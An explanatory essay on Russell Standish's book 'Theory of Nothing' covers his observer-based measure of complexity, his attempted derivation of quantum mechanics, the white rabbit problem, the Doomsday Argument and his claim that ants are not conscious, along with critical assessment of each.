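# Russell Standish's "Theory of Nothing": anthropic reasoning, observers and minds

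## Who Russell Standish is and what "Theory of Nothing" claims

Russell K. Standish is an Australian computational scientist who has mostly studied complex systems, such as ecologies and economies, and computer models of evolution. His 2006 book *Theory of Nothing* is about why the universe has the laws it has. It presents one of a small family of ensemble theories, which hold that every possible world exists and that we find ourselves in one that allows observers. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had each proposed such a theory in the 1990s. Standish gives the observer a much larger role than they did, arguing that the laws of physics follow in large part from what it takes to be an observer.

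### Career

Standish trained as a physicist, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He took an honours degree at the University of Western Australia and a doctorate at the Australian National University between 1986 and 1990. His doctorate was in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics, which relates the motion of molecules to the behaviour of gases and fluids that are not in equilibrium. He joined the University of New South Wales in Sydney in 1993 as a parallel programming consultant and directed its High Performance Computing Support Unit from August 1997 to March 2005. He was an adjunct associate professor in the university's mathematics school from 2002 to 2009 and a visiting professor there from 2009 to 2015. He has run a programming consultancy since 2006 and still writes papers on the complexity of networks.

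Standish did some of his research with Ecolab, software he developed from the mid-1990s. The original Ecolab model simulates an evolving ecology. Equations of the predator-prey type govern the size of each species' population, while mutation keeps adding new species that may or may not survive. He later turned the software into a general toolkit for agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates many individuals and their interactions. He also experimented with Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs.

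The philosophy grew out of this work. In *The importance of the observer in science* (2005), Standish described his task as understanding how evolution keeps producing complexity and novelty. No evolutionary computer program had clearly done the same, and researchers disagreed on how to measure complexity. Standish concluded that they could not measure it without specifying an observer, and he applied that conclusion to cosmology.

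### The Everything list

The book's other source was an email discussion group. In January 1998 the cryptographer Wei Dai announced a list for people interested in "the idea that all possible universes exist". Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, suggested starting with the questions of what the set of all possible universes contains, how likely a person is to be in one universe rather than another, and why the future seems orderly but less so than the past. He also suggested reading Tegmark's and Schmidhuber's papers and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Doomsday Argument, which tries to estimate how long humanity will last from one person's place in the order of births.

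The list's members included Hal Finney and Tim May, both prominent cypherpunks (programmers who promoted cryptography to defend privacy), and the Belgian logician Bruno Marchal, who later became one of Standish's main opponents in debate. Tegmark took part occasionally. Tegmark (2007) sent the group his new work in *A sequel to my 1996 "ultimate ensemble theory" paper*, apologised for not having followed the discussions, and said that the members' interest had kept him going despite discouragement from mainstream academia. Marchal replied within days, correcting Tegmark on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and complaining that he was still ignoring the mind–body problem, the question of how an observer's experience attaches to a mathematical structure. He added that Schmidhuber had left the list more than five years before without answering members' questions.

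By then the archive was hard for newcomers to follow, since members wrote technically and kept referring to earlier exchanges. The list needed something like a FAQ, but nobody had time to write one. Standish meant his book partly as a summary of the list's ideas, which he also discussed alongside the older philosophical literature. Many of the ideas in the book are therefore the group's and not his alone.

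### The thesis and the title

Standish starts by assuming that everything exists and that the reality we observe must be compatible with our existence within it. The second assumption is a version of the anthropic principle. It provides nearly all of the theory's predictive power, because a theory that allows everything predicts nothing until some possibilities are ruled out.

The title can be read in two ways. One is that the more a scientific theory covers, the less it can predict without extra assumptions, so an ultimate theory of everything would be a theory of nothing. In the more literal reading, the title refers to Standish's argument that the collection of all possible descriptions contains no information, and so amounts to Nothing.

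Standish stated the central thesis a year before the book appeared: "Physics is actually emergent from psychology." In his view, psychology must in turn emerge from physics, because observers are part of the world they observe. By "psychology" he means very general features of observing, such as living through time and attaching meanings to data, not human temperament. He accepted that this is a form of idealism, the view that appearances come first and the material world second. He believed that he had derived the basic rules of quantum mechanics from properties of observers, and offered the extension to the rest of physics as a conjecture.

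Substantial reviews of *Theory of Nothing* are hard to find. Its Goodreads page has 57 ratings and seven short reviews. The most pointed criticism there comes from Ivan Vuković, a theoretical physicist, who liked the derivation of quantum mechanics but found the anthropic reasoning sloppy and some of its sampling assumptions "patently absurd".

### Complexity for an observer

Simple measures of complexity fail on easy examples. If we count parts, a heap of sand is more complex than a car. Standish (2008) pointed out in *Concept and Definition of Complexity* that if we count only the different kinds of part, a shopping list can be as complex as a Shakespeare play, because both use the same 26 letters.

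Computer scientists usually prefer Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. In *On Complexity and Emergence* (2001), Standish objected to it on two grounds. First, the result depends on the computer, because for any two strings there are two machines that rank them in opposite orders. Second, random strings score highest, even though a reader learns nothing from a page of random letters, because no program much shorter than a random string can print it.

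His remedy was to treat complexity as a property of descriptions as read by a particular observer. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Juliet says that her ears have not yet "drunk" a hundred words of Romeo's. If "drunk" were changed to "heard", an ordinary theatre-goer would not notice, though an actor who has often played the scene might. Both versions mean *Romeo and Juliet* to the theatre-goer, so the class of texts with that meaning is larger for the theatre-goer than for the actor.

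An observer, for the purposes of the theory, is whatever sorts descriptions into such classes. Let the descriptions be strings of 0s and 1s of length L, of which there are 2^L, and let ω be the number of them that the observer reads as having one particular meaning. A string picked at random then has that meaning with probability ω/2^L. Claude Shannon's information theory assigns −log2(p) bits of information to a message of probability p, so the complexity of the meaning is

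C = L − log2(ω).

Suppose that L is 10 and the observer cares only about the first three bits. The other seven can take any values, so the class contains ω = 2^7 = 128 of the 1,024 strings, and C = 10 − 7 = 3 bits. With strings of length 20, the class grows to 2^17 and C is still 3. Standish can let his descriptions be infinitely long because the observer reads only a finite beginning, and the bits after it don't affect C. If the actor's class is exactly half the size of the theatre-goer's, *Romeo and Juliet* is one bit more complex for the actor.

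Standish's formula gives Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, in the special case where the "observer" is a computer and two programs count as equivalent when they produce the same output.

Random strings give quite different results when the observer is a human reader. Suppose a reader finds a pattern in 24 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings and sees the other 1,000 as the same meaningless jumble. For "jumble", ω is 1,000 and C is about 0.03 bits. C is this low because the reader does not tell the 1,000 strings apart, although each one is still as hard to print as before.

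The formula works less well for very regular strings. To an observer who reads every bit literally, ten zeros in a row are the only string with that meaning, so ω = 1 and C = 10, the maximum. Standish found this problem when he applied the measure to abstract networks. The completely connected network, one of the plainest structures possible, came out as the most complex, a result he called perverse. A version of the measure that first compresses the description reduces the problem, but no one knows a practical way to compute it. The formula therefore matches the intuition that noise and monotony are both simple only if the observer already treats different noisy strings as having the same meaning and recognizes repetition immediately.

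### Why everything contains no information

Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that holds every possible 410-page book of 1,312,000 characters drawn from 25 symbols. A librarian needs about 6.1 million bits to pick out one book, because every character must be specified, so finding the true history of the world there is as much work as writing it. The librarian can specify the whole library without choosing anything.

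The formula gives the same result. If the class consists of all strings of length L, then ω = 2^L and C = L − L = 0. In *Why Occam's Razor* (2004), Standish took as his ensemble all infinitely long strings of 0s and 1s, all equally likely. Its information content is zero because no bits are specified, and he called it "ontologically equivalent to Nothing". Schmidhuber's ensemble needs a computer, at least an abstract one, to run the programs that generate its worlds, while Standish's relies only on observers to interpret the strings. He also argued that meanings with low complexity take up a larger share of the ensemble, which would explain why simple laws do so well in science.

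The collection is free of information within the space of bitstrings. But the formula counts only the bits needed to select something from a space that is already given. It doesn't explain why there should be a space of bitstrings, or why every string in it should have equal weight. An empty world needs no selecting either. Standish's argument is therefore weaker as a case that "everything" and "nothing" are the same than as a case that "everything" is no more arbitrary a starting point.

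### Emergence as a gap between two languages

Standish takes a similar approach to emergence, the appearance in a system of something that was not in its specification. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the word's use from physics to sociology, opens with the lack of an agreed definition. Standish defines it using two descriptions of one system, a microdescription of its smallest working parts and a macrodescription in some other vocabulary. A phenomenon is emergent if the macrolanguage has a basic concept for it that no one can express in the microlanguage.

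Flowing water is an example. The microlanguage has terms for molecules, their positions and velocities, and the forces between them, while the macrolanguage has terms for currents and eddies. An eddy can stay behind a rock for hours while different molecules pass through it, so it is not any particular set of molecules. A complete simulation of the molecules would still contain the eddy. For Standish, emergence therefore does not mean that the microdescription is wrong, and an observer can still call eddies emergent after they stop being surprising.

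Not every large-scale quantity qualifies so easily. The temperature of a gas, for example, can be translated back into molecular terms as an average over its molecules' energies. Standish emphasized irreversibility instead. Newton's laws would let every molecule retrace its path, yet stirred water comes to rest and never stirs itself. He attributed this to observers treating all molecular arrangements with the same temperature and density as one state, since a system is likelier to wander into a state that covers more arrangements. Entropy is the logarithm of that number of arrangements, so it is closely related to log2(ω). This grouping cannot fully explain irreversibility, because the same counting applied backwards in time would imply a disordered past as well. Physicists usually add that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

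The strength of Standish's definition of emergence depends on what the microlanguage can express. His favourite example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Standish counts it as emergent because it can occur anywhere and in several orientations, while the rule refers only to cells and their neighbours. The biologist Robert Rosen would have called it a complicated combination of simple machines. If the microlanguage can include phrases like "this pattern, at any position", Rosen's view seems stronger. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives a later formal definition that keeps the observer but drops the test of vocabulary. Under this definition, behaviour is emergent for an observer whose theory and data are not enough to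 compute it. A lone glider would therefore not be emergent for an observer who knows the rule and the starting pattern, because they could work out its path.

Standish argued that complexity and emergence depend on context, but that this does not make them matters of opinion. Entropy depends on the choice of large-scale variables, yet two physicists who choose the same ones will get the same value. Similarly, biologists who agree on what counts as a species could, in principle, agree on how complex its genome is. Standish accepted that complexity is "meaningless" where observers share no scheme of classification.

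This answer works well for physicists and biologists, who already share a classification scheme. It is harder to apply to the universe as a whole, where the observers are supposed to account for the physics and no outside convention determines which of their classifications to use. The complete ensemble has zero complexity for every observer, but the complexity of any particular world, including ours, still depends on the observer.

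## From all possible descriptions to simple laws and quantum mechanics

In *Why Occam's Razor*, which he first circulated in 1999 and published in 2004, Standish argues that observers should expect to find themselves in a world with simple laws, and that those laws should have the mathematical form of quantum mechanics. He meant the argument to explain why Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler theories, works so well.

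### Why a simple world outweighs a complex one

Standish models the observer in his complexity formula as a computable function from strings to meanings. The function must return a meaning after reading finitely many bits, because an observer who could never finish interpreting anything would not be an observer.

All strings are equally likely, and a meaning's complexity is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of strings that have that meaning, so a meaning with complexity C has weight 2^−C. A world that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. The 10-bit world therefore has 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the 30-bit world.

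Standish then adds Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers of your kind. He takes this to mean that, among the worlds that can contain us, we should expect to be in one of those with the greatest weight. We should therefore find ourselves in one of the simplest worlds that can support observers.

This compares one simple world with one complex world, but complex worlds can far outnumber simple ones. Suppose an observer sees a single world in all the strings that start with ten zeros, but reads 30 bits of every other string and treats each combination as a different world. The 10-bit world has about a million times the weight of any other. It still covers only 1/1,024 of the strings, so if all these worlds are equally well populated, a randomly chosen inhabitant is almost certainly in a 30-bit world. Standish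 also needs to assume that complex worlds with observers are rare even when added together.

Hal Finney (2005) raised an empirical doubt in *Re: White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*. He pointed out that the Game of Life has far simpler rules than our physics, yet supports computation and might even allow intelligence to evolve. Stephen Wolfram had surveyed simple computational systems and estimated that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 of them could maintain stable structures with interesting behaviour. On those figures, life should need far less physical law than our universe seems to have. Finney concluded that if all universes exist, either ours is much simpler than we think or these very simple ones cannot produce stable living things. He considered this a real prediction, though he didn't know how soon anyone could refute it.

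### Tegmark's structures and Schmidhuber's programs

Max Tegmark's ensemble consists of every self-consistent mathematical structure, all of which he takes to exist physically. Jürgen Schmidhuber's consists of the worlds generated by every program for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The choice of machine matters little, because a program written for one will run on another once we attach a translator.

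Standish argued that Tegmark's ensemble must lie inside Schmidhuber's, since a computer can store a structure's axioms as bits and then list all the theorems that follow. Maloney (1999), in *Re: White Rabbits and QM*, objected that pairing the members of two collections does not put one collection inside the other. Standish (1999) replied under the same title that his pairing was an embedding, meaning that it preserved the structure of each member. In the published paper he conceded that, strictly, the argument covers only the part of mathematics whose theorems a computer can list. Paddy Leahy, another list member, insisted in the exchange with Finney that Tegmark's ensemble is larger, because some mathematical objects take infinitely many bits to describe. But Leahy found it hard to imagine observers in anything so arbitrary, so the difference may not affect what we should expect to see.

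The choice of weights matters more. Leahy complained that we can get any answer we like by picking the right measure. He suspected that if we lived in an obviously complicated universe, people would be writing papers about "natural" measures that favour complexity. Finney replied that mathematicians had invented the simplicity-favouring distribution decades earlier for other purposes, though he agreed that the case for it was far from complete. Standish's equal weighting looks less open to this complaint, but it favours simple worlds only through the observer's function, so someone who wanted a different answer could pick a different function.

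Schmidhuber's theory also differs from Standish's on a point that experiments might settle. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber considered a machine with limited resources, on which worlds that need a lot of computation would be unlikely. Events that physicists treat as random, such as the timing of radioactive decay, would then come from a short pseudorandom program, and someone could in principle discover the pattern, though nobody has. The prediction is much easier to confirm than to refute, because a short program can produce a sequence that passes every practical test of randomness. Standish's theory gives no reason to expect such a pattern, since he allows the bits of a string to be as random as coin tosses.

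### White rabbits

If the bits an observer reads are random, the observer should expect any order in them to collapse almost at once. Suppose the first 1,000 bits describe an orderly past, and only one sequence of the next 20 bits would continue the pattern. If every sequence is equally likely, the chance of getting that one is about one in a million. The philosopher John Leslie called this problem the failure of induction. Members of the Everything list called it the white rabbit problem, after the rabbit in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

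Standish worked out his answer by email with Alastair Malcolm in July 1999, starting from what he called "don't care" bits. Malcolm (1999), in *Re: White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, quoted Standish's proposal that only the first n bits of each infinite string carry information. The remaining bits are random, but they do no harm because nobody reads them.

Three days later, in a message that Malcolm also quoted, Standish considered a "contrived" universe whose program has a bug that makes it process the random bits too. He accepted that this universe would have the same measure as the one we observe, and asked how many such buggy programs still work well enough to support consciousness, compared with the number of correct programs.

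Standish's published answer was that observers are robust. Evolution has made us efficient at recognizing patterns despite errors, because our ancestors had to quickly tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock. For each string that an observer reads as "lion", the observer reads many similar strings the same way. Standish noted that Turing machines generally lack this robustness, since a single wrong bit can change the output completely, but artificial neural networks can classify very noisy images. Meaningful miracles remain possible but extremely improbable. For air to turn into a fire-breathing dragon, the description would have to specify the states of about 10^30 molecules, which takes vastly more information than specifying the big bang and the laws of physics.

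This is a good explanation of why we don't see dragons, but a weaker one of why we don't see the world turn into noise. Any particular miracle is rare, while order can break down in enormously many ways. A robust observer can ignore some noise, as we can follow a film through some snow on the screen. But if the bits that describe tomorrow are all random, the observer won't find an ordinary tomorrow in them.

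Standish can avoid this by putting the laws into the first n bits and letting the observer's function work out the rest of history from them. But the order then comes from the function, and we still need to know why observers have such functions. Evolution doesn't explain this, because natural selection can only favour lion detectors in a world where lions keep their characteristics over time. Standish also formally requires each meaning to cover a region of strings with positive weight. This condition doesn't capture robustness, because an observer who reads the first thousand bits literally and then stops also satisfies it.

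Malcolm's own version is stronger. Malcolm (2000), in *WR/Induction failure problem*, argued that a breakdown of induction would require a more complex universe, and that such universes are rarer. He thought this also explained the lack of clear cases of paranormal events. The argument might work if strings are programs, because an exception such as "from next Tuesday, gravity repels" makes the program longer, and 20 extra bits cut its weight by a factor of about a million. The computer running the program turns a short law into a long, orderly history. Standish removed the computer, so he has to assume observers who read strings in much the way a computer would. His account explains why such observers see order, but not why we should expect observers to read strings that way.

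### Deriving the form of quantum mechanics

To get from simple laws to quantum laws, Standish makes two assumptions about conscious observers. The TIME postulate is that they have experiences in sequence. Even a computer needs time to separate the states it passes through. The PROJECTION postulate is that the simple description we live in describes a developing ensemble of possible experiences, not one fixed history. Each possible experience has its own observer, and because nothing distinguishes these observers beforehand, the outcome seems random to each of them. Standish adopts this postulate because it lets a very simple process generate very complex experiences, somewhat as Darwinian evolution does, and he suspected that consciousness requires a certain amount of complexity in the experienced world.

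Let ψ be the ensemble of possibilities at some moment. At this stage it is only a collection, with no quantum properties. Suppose that a lamp is about to flash red, green or blue, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Looking at the lamp divides ψ into three parts with those weights. Standish calls the operation of keeping only the red part a projection, which we can write as P(red). He defines the sum of two projections as the operation that keeps both parts, so

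P(red) + P(green) = P(red or green),

and the probability of "red or green" is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

Standish next assumes that probabilities add even when outcomes overlap, which departs from ordinary probability. Suppose the flash is "red or green" with probability 5/6 and "green or blue" with probability 1/2. To find the probability that at least one of these outcomes happens, we would normally subtract the shared green part, which gives 5/6 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 1. Plain addition gives 4/3. A probability cannot exceed 1, so he reinterprets the sum as a measure of observers, some of whom ask whether the flash is red or green while others ask whether it is green or blue. If A and B are the two outcomes, 2P(A) + 3P(B) stands for two observers who ask the first question and three who ask the second. Sums like this let him treat ensembles as vectors, which we can add together and multiply by numbers.

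He then allows the multipliers to be complex numbers, which include multiples of the square root of −1, because "the most general measure distributions are complex". It is hard to see what −1 observers could be, but Standish says such weights correspond to observers who choose a measurement incompatible with ours. His example is the spin of an electron, which can be up or down along a vertical axis. The quantum states "up plus down" and "up minus down" look the same to observers who measure vertically, but give opposite results to those who measure along a horizontal axis.

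A space of vectors also needs an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number showing how much they overlap. If φₐ and ξₐ are the multipliers of two vectors for outcome a, and pₐ is the probability of that outcome, Standish's rule is

⟨φ, ξ⟩ = Σ φ̄ₐ ξₐ pₐ,

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. He uses the axioms of probability once more to argue that the space has no gaps, which makes it a Hilbert space, the setting for standard quantum mechanics.

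Finally, he lets ψ change with time according to dψ/dt = H(ψ). He assumes that observing does not alter the physics, so each part of ψ obeys the same law as the whole. The law is then linear, which means the parts can evolve separately and the results can be added up. The total probability must also stay at 1, so H must be i times a Hermitian operator, the kind that represents measurable quantities in quantum mechanics. The equation then has the general form of Schrödinger's equation.

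### What the derivation leaves out

In *Why Quantum Mechanics?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson split the question of why the world is quantum-mechanical into several parts. Why are amplitudes (the numbers from which we calculate probabilities) complex? Why are changes unitary (linear and length-preserving)? Why does the Born rule, which squares the size of an amplitude to get a probability, hold? And why do systems combine by the tensor product, the operation that makes entanglement possible? Standish proposes answers to all but the last. His derivation deals with one observer and one ensemble, and has no rule for combining two systems.

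Standish acknowledged that he had not derived the correspondence principle, the rule for replacing the position and momentum of classical physics with quantum operators. He referred readers to the physicist Victor Stenger, who had tried to derive it from symmetries. The argument also does not pick out any particular H, the part of the equation that contains the forces and masses, so we could not use it to work out that hydrogen exists or to calculate the colours of light it emits.

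### Whether the steps work

We can apply most of the same construction to an ordinary die, whose six outcomes each have probability 1/6. If we define projections, add them, allow complex multipliers and use Standish's inner product, we get a Hilbert space, but the die is still classical. Interference depends on incompatible measurements, meaning measurements whose order matters, but Standish's projections all refer to one set of outcomes, so they can be applied in any order. He introduces incompatible measurements only when he uses electron spin to explain negative weights, and that example comes from quantum mechanics, the theory he is trying to derive.

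The derivation of the Born rule is circular in a similar way. In the lamp example, the inner product of the red part with itself is 1/2 because the inner product is defined using the probability of red. If we rescale the red part to length 1 and square its overlap with ψ, we just recover the 1/2 that we put in. But in quantum mechanics, the Born rule uses one vector to give the odds for every possible measurement, including those incompatible with the one we started with. Standish does not show that an inner product built from the probabilities of one measurement gives the right odds for another.

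Standish also assumes that addition extends to overlapping outcomes. He can fairly treat the plus sign as only a label for "or" before this step, but the step is supposed to establish that it behaves like addition, and the rule for "or" in probability theory subtracts the overlap. His later argument for linear change doesn't justify this, since it assumes that the parts of ψ evolve without affecting one another. That is a natural assumption for someone who already accepts the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. In support of linearity, he cited Steven Weinberg, who had tried to build a non-linear quantum theory and found it very hard to preserve causality. Weinberg's difficulty is evidence that quantum mechanics is hard to modify, but not that observers require it.

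"Most general" is also an unreliable guide to which numbers to use. Mathematicians have number systems that extend the complex numbers, such as the quaternions, and physicists have formulated versions of quantum mechanics with them. Standish would need to explain why he stops at the complex numbers. He would also need to reconcile the principle with the paper's earlier claim that we should expect the simplest world that could contain us. Perhaps a more general structure is simpler because it needs fewer bits to rule things out, but he does not work this out.

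The history of the argument makes it look more like an attempt to explain a known result than a prediction. One list member suggested in *Re: Why physical laws* that the complex Hilbert space might be the most general structure able to contain conscious beings, and proposed to "work backwards" from it to find the reasons. Announcing his draft in *White Rabbits and QM*, Standish (1999) described quantum mechanics as "the most general linear theory" compatible with the anthropic principle. By 2004 he claimed to have derived the linearity as well. Working backwards is legitimate, but reaching a result known in advance is little evidence that each step of the argument is sound.

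Discussion of the problem continued on the list. In *The Incessant Arguments about MWI* (2024), a participant credited Gleason's theorem with "the heavy lifting" in getting quantum probabilities, but was dissatisfied that Schrödinger's equation already assumes a complex Hilbert space. Gleason proved that in a Hilbert space of three or more dimensions, the Born rule is the only way to assign probabilities if an outcome's probability does not depend on what else we measure alongside it. Deriving the Hilbert space itself is harder. In a doctoral thesis at York University in Canada, Randall (2014) reviewed attempts to derive the Born rule from the viewpoint of observers inside the wavefunction and judged them unsuccessful or only partly successful.

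### Other routes from observers to physics

Standish linked his PROJECTION postulate to the work of Bruno Marchal, who assumes that a mind is a computation. Among all possible programs, infinitely many pass through your mind's current state and then continue differently. Marchal argues that physics must be the statistics of those continuations. He has tried to derive physics from the logic of what a machine can prove about itself, and found a logic of observation that resembles the one physicists use for quantum measurements. He derives less physics than Standish claims to, and no equation of motion, but he also relies less on concepts from quantum mechanics.

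The physicist Roy Frieden got much closer to specific equations. His *Physics from Fisher Information* (1998) uses a statistical measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, such as a particle's position. Frieden compares the information in the observer's data, I, with the information bound up in the thing observed, J. He looks for laws that make the difference I − J stationary, meaning that small changes to the solution leave the difference almost the same. He recovered Schrödinger's equation and many others this way, including some of the dynamics missing from Standish's account. But he has to find a suitable J for each problem, and that choice can build in much of the physics.

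Masanes (2018), in *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are operationally redundant*, went in the opposite direction to Standish. The proof starts with the Hilbert space and unitary change, without explaining why there should be a Hilbert space, and derives the Born rule and the rule for updating a state after a measurement. The observer has a small but essential role in choosing how to divide a system into subsystems, and because this is a choice, it should not affect the predictions. The proof also assumes that finitely many parameters can characterize an ensemble on a finite-dimensional space. It is much more rigorous than Standish's argument and uses combined systems, which he leaves out.

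Markus Müller, who worked on that proof, also developed a theory that starts from the observer alone. In *Law without law* (2020), he represents an observer's present state as a finite string of bits and postulates that simple continuations are more likely than complex ones, using the same kind of weighting as Schmidhuber. He proved that such an observer will very probably come to see a world with simple probabilistic laws. Unlike Standish's equal weighting of strings, Müller's postulate explains why past regularities should continue. However, it does not produce the full mathematics of quantum mechanics.

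## The anthropic principle, the Doomsday Argument and whether ants are conscious

The 2^−C weighting gives simple worlds more weight than complex ones, so an empty world, which takes no bits to specify, should outweigh all others. By Occam's razor alone, we should therefore observe nothing, a problem Standish calls the Occam catastrophe. He avoids it with the anthropic principle. An empty world has no observers, so we should compare only worlds that can contain them, and those must be complex enough for something like a brain to evolve.

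### Why the observed world has to contain the observer

Standish saw that the principle, though it sounds like a truism, could fail for someone raised from birth in a virtual reality. If the simulation showed only a few coloured shapes, the person would be conscious of a world in which no brain could evolve. Their brain would have to exist somewhere, but not in the world they see. If observers can experience worlds like this, the catastrophe returns, because a blank is still the simplest thing to experience.

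Standish answers that consciousness requires self-awareness. To be aware of yourself, you have to find yourself in the world you observe, so that world must be able to contain you. On the Everything list in March 2008, Standish wrote that the self-awareness requirement "comes from the anthropic principle reasoning". His reasoning is that we see a complex world, the anthropic principle would explain why, and the principle holds only if conscious beings are self-aware. But anyone who doubts that all possible worlds exist has no catastrophe to prevent, so this argument gives them no reason to accept the requirement.

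He gave a more independent argument in the same message. It starts from the premise that a physical process carries information only if some observer interprets it symbolically. Whether a process is conscious can't depend on an outsider's interpretation, so a conscious process must interpret itself. Standish equates this with being self-aware, which is doubtful because a bee's brain might use its own signals about a flower to steer towards it without representing the bee at all.

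Self-awareness also doesn't fully solve the virtual reality problem. Someone raised in a simulation could watch an avatar's hands move and recognize them as their own, even if the avatar were just a few lines on a screen, in a world without chemistry or evolution. Standish needs the stronger claim that observers must find in their world whatever makes them conscious.

Psychologists often test an animal's self-awareness by putting a mark where the animal can see it only in a mirror, then watching whether the animal touches the mark. Dogs fail this test, but a list member called Jason objected that dogs recognize things by smell, and that humans might fail a test based on scent. Standish agreed and said he had made the same point in his book. Jason also mentioned "ego death", in which people lose their sense of self but stay conscious. Standish replied that a conscious being needs the capacity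 for self-awareness but doesn't have to exercise it all the time. Two Belgian biologists have since reported that ants with blue paint on their heads try to clean it off in front of a mirror. If that result holds up, either ants have some self-awareness or the mirror test is a poor measure of it.

### The Doomsday Argument

Standish also applies the self-sampling assumption to our place in history. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Humanity might end after 200 billion births, or it might reach 200 trillion. If you are a random sample from everyone who will ever live, your chance of having your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. Your rank therefore favours the short future by a factor of 1,000. Someone who had given the short future a 1% chance should now give it about 91%.

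Nick Bostrom, who developed the assumption at length in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), did not accept this conclusion. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, he called the argument inconclusive and said it treats us as a random sample only metaphorically.

The argument limits the number of future births, so we need a population model to turn it into a date. At 130 million births a year, another 100 billion would take about 770 years. If births grew by 2% a year, they would take about 140 years. The population model in appendix B of Standish's book gives a worst case of just over a century. If birth rates fall, though, the same number of births could be spread over many thousands of years. *Ants are not Conscious* (Standish, 2008) describes the predicted event as a population crash, which need not mean extinction.

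The estimate also depends on what we count. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* counts years of human experience instead of births. People have lived one or two trillion person-years so far, and a population of seven billion would add as many again in about 200 years.

People in earlier centuries could have used the same reasoning. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* calculates the dates they would have predicted, going back to 2000 BC, and argues that they would have found those dates reasonable. Its evidence is mostly religious, such as the expectation among followers of Joachim of Fiore that a new age would begin in 1260. Early wrong predictions don't refute the argument, because it is bound to mislead people born early and relies only on most people not being born early.

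### Ways out of the argument

Standish considered several ways to avoid the Doomsday Argument's conclusion. One is that the number of observers may be infinite, in which case there is no obvious way to pick one at random. He illustrated this with the whole numbers. Half of them are even when listed in the usual order, but only a quarter are when three odd numbers follow each even one. The argument therefore has no definite answer for an infinite population, unless something else determines how to weight the observers.

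The existence of aliens could also undermine the Doomsday Argument. If alien observers vastly outnumber humans whatever happens to us, your chance of being the 100-billionth human is about one divided by the number of aliens, and it hardly changes if humanity lasts a thousand times longer. But if most alien civilizations could also have either a short future or a long one, the argument applies again, as a prediction about civilizations in general.

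Humanity's successors might also fall outside our reference class, the set of beings from which we treat ourselves as randomly drawn. Births within that class could then end soon even if civilization continued. Standish called the displacement of humans by machines "a frightening possibility". Because he takes the class to include all conscious beings, he inferred that posthumans outside it would not be conscious. A civilization of such machines could still be very capable. His inference fails if the class is narrower. For example, if it contains only people who are unsure when humanity will end, conscious successors who know the answer would fall outside it.

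The many-worlds interpretation guarantees that humanity survives for a very long time in some branches. But this doesn't make survival likely. If the long-lived branches had much weight, most observers would live late in them, and we would again be unusually early. (Standish's argument for individual survival in many worlds samples moments of experience instead of births.)

A more general reply is the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for theories with more observers. This makes the 200-trillion future 1,000 times more likely before you consider your birth rank, so it exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument. According to *SIA doomsday*, people developed the assumption for this purpose, but it leads to a different doomsday argument. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, used a standard example to illustrate another strange consequence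 of the assumption. If physicists were evenly split between a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion times more, a philosopher could declare the larger one a trillion times more likely without doing an experiment.

### Why you were not born Chinese

There are probably more than two million ants for every human. If ants are conscious, a randomly chosen conscious being is far more likely to be an ant than a person. Standish concluded that ants are probably not conscious.

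Standish first made the argument in his book and then in the 2008 paper, which he revised in 2013. In the first version of the paper, he also announced a new mechanism for producing power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. He dropped the mechanism from the abstract of the final version but still mentions it in the introduction.

Standish called the obvious objection the Chinese paradox. China has about 50 times the population of his native Australia, but it would be absurd for him to conclude from being Australian that Chinese people are unconscious. He answered that the question is badly posed, because about 20% of people are Chinese and so not being Chinese is unsurprising.

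He also tried to show that we should not expect to be born in a large country. In his original argument, the number of countries with population x was proportional to 1/x, so the rarity of large countries exactly offset their size. After the computer scientist Aaron Clauset corrected him, he replaced this with a lognormal curve, a bell curve in the logarithm of population, which fitted the data about 10^11 times better. He concluded that a person is more likely to come from a middle-ranked country such as Kuwait or Estonia than from India or China.

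Neither curve shows this. A 1/x law gives equal numbers of countries between 10 and 100 million people and between 100 million and a billion, so the second group contains ten times as many people. The lognormal curve peaks near the size of Kuwait or Estonia if we compare ranges of equal width, such as a million people, but large countries cover far more of these ranges. On Standish's fitted figures, half of all people would live in countries with more than about 1.4 billion inhabitants.

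Standish's count of actual populations is a better answer. India and China together had 2.4 billion people, countries of 100 million to a billion had 1.5 billion, and countries of 10 to 100 million had 2.1 billion. About a third of people therefore lived in a country in Australia's size range.

If Chinese people were unconscious, the number of conscious humans would fall by a fifth, and the chance of being any particular Australian would rise by a factor of only 1.25. That increase is far too small to outweigh the overwhelming reasons for thinking that Chinese people are conscious. Removing ants from the class of conscious beings, by contrast, raises the chance of being a particular human by a factor of millions.

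### From ants to body mass

Ants are a whole family of species and humans are only one, so Standish thought the comparison depended too much on human taxonomy. He therefore asked what body mass we should expect to have if we are a random sample from all conscious animals.

Let P(m) be the number of individual animals of mass m, and S(m) the number of species. According to Damuth's law, a species' population density is proportional to m^(−3/4), so animals 16 times heavier are about eight times rarer. Multiplying the number of species by the typical population of each gives

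P(m) ∝ S(m) × m^(−3/4).

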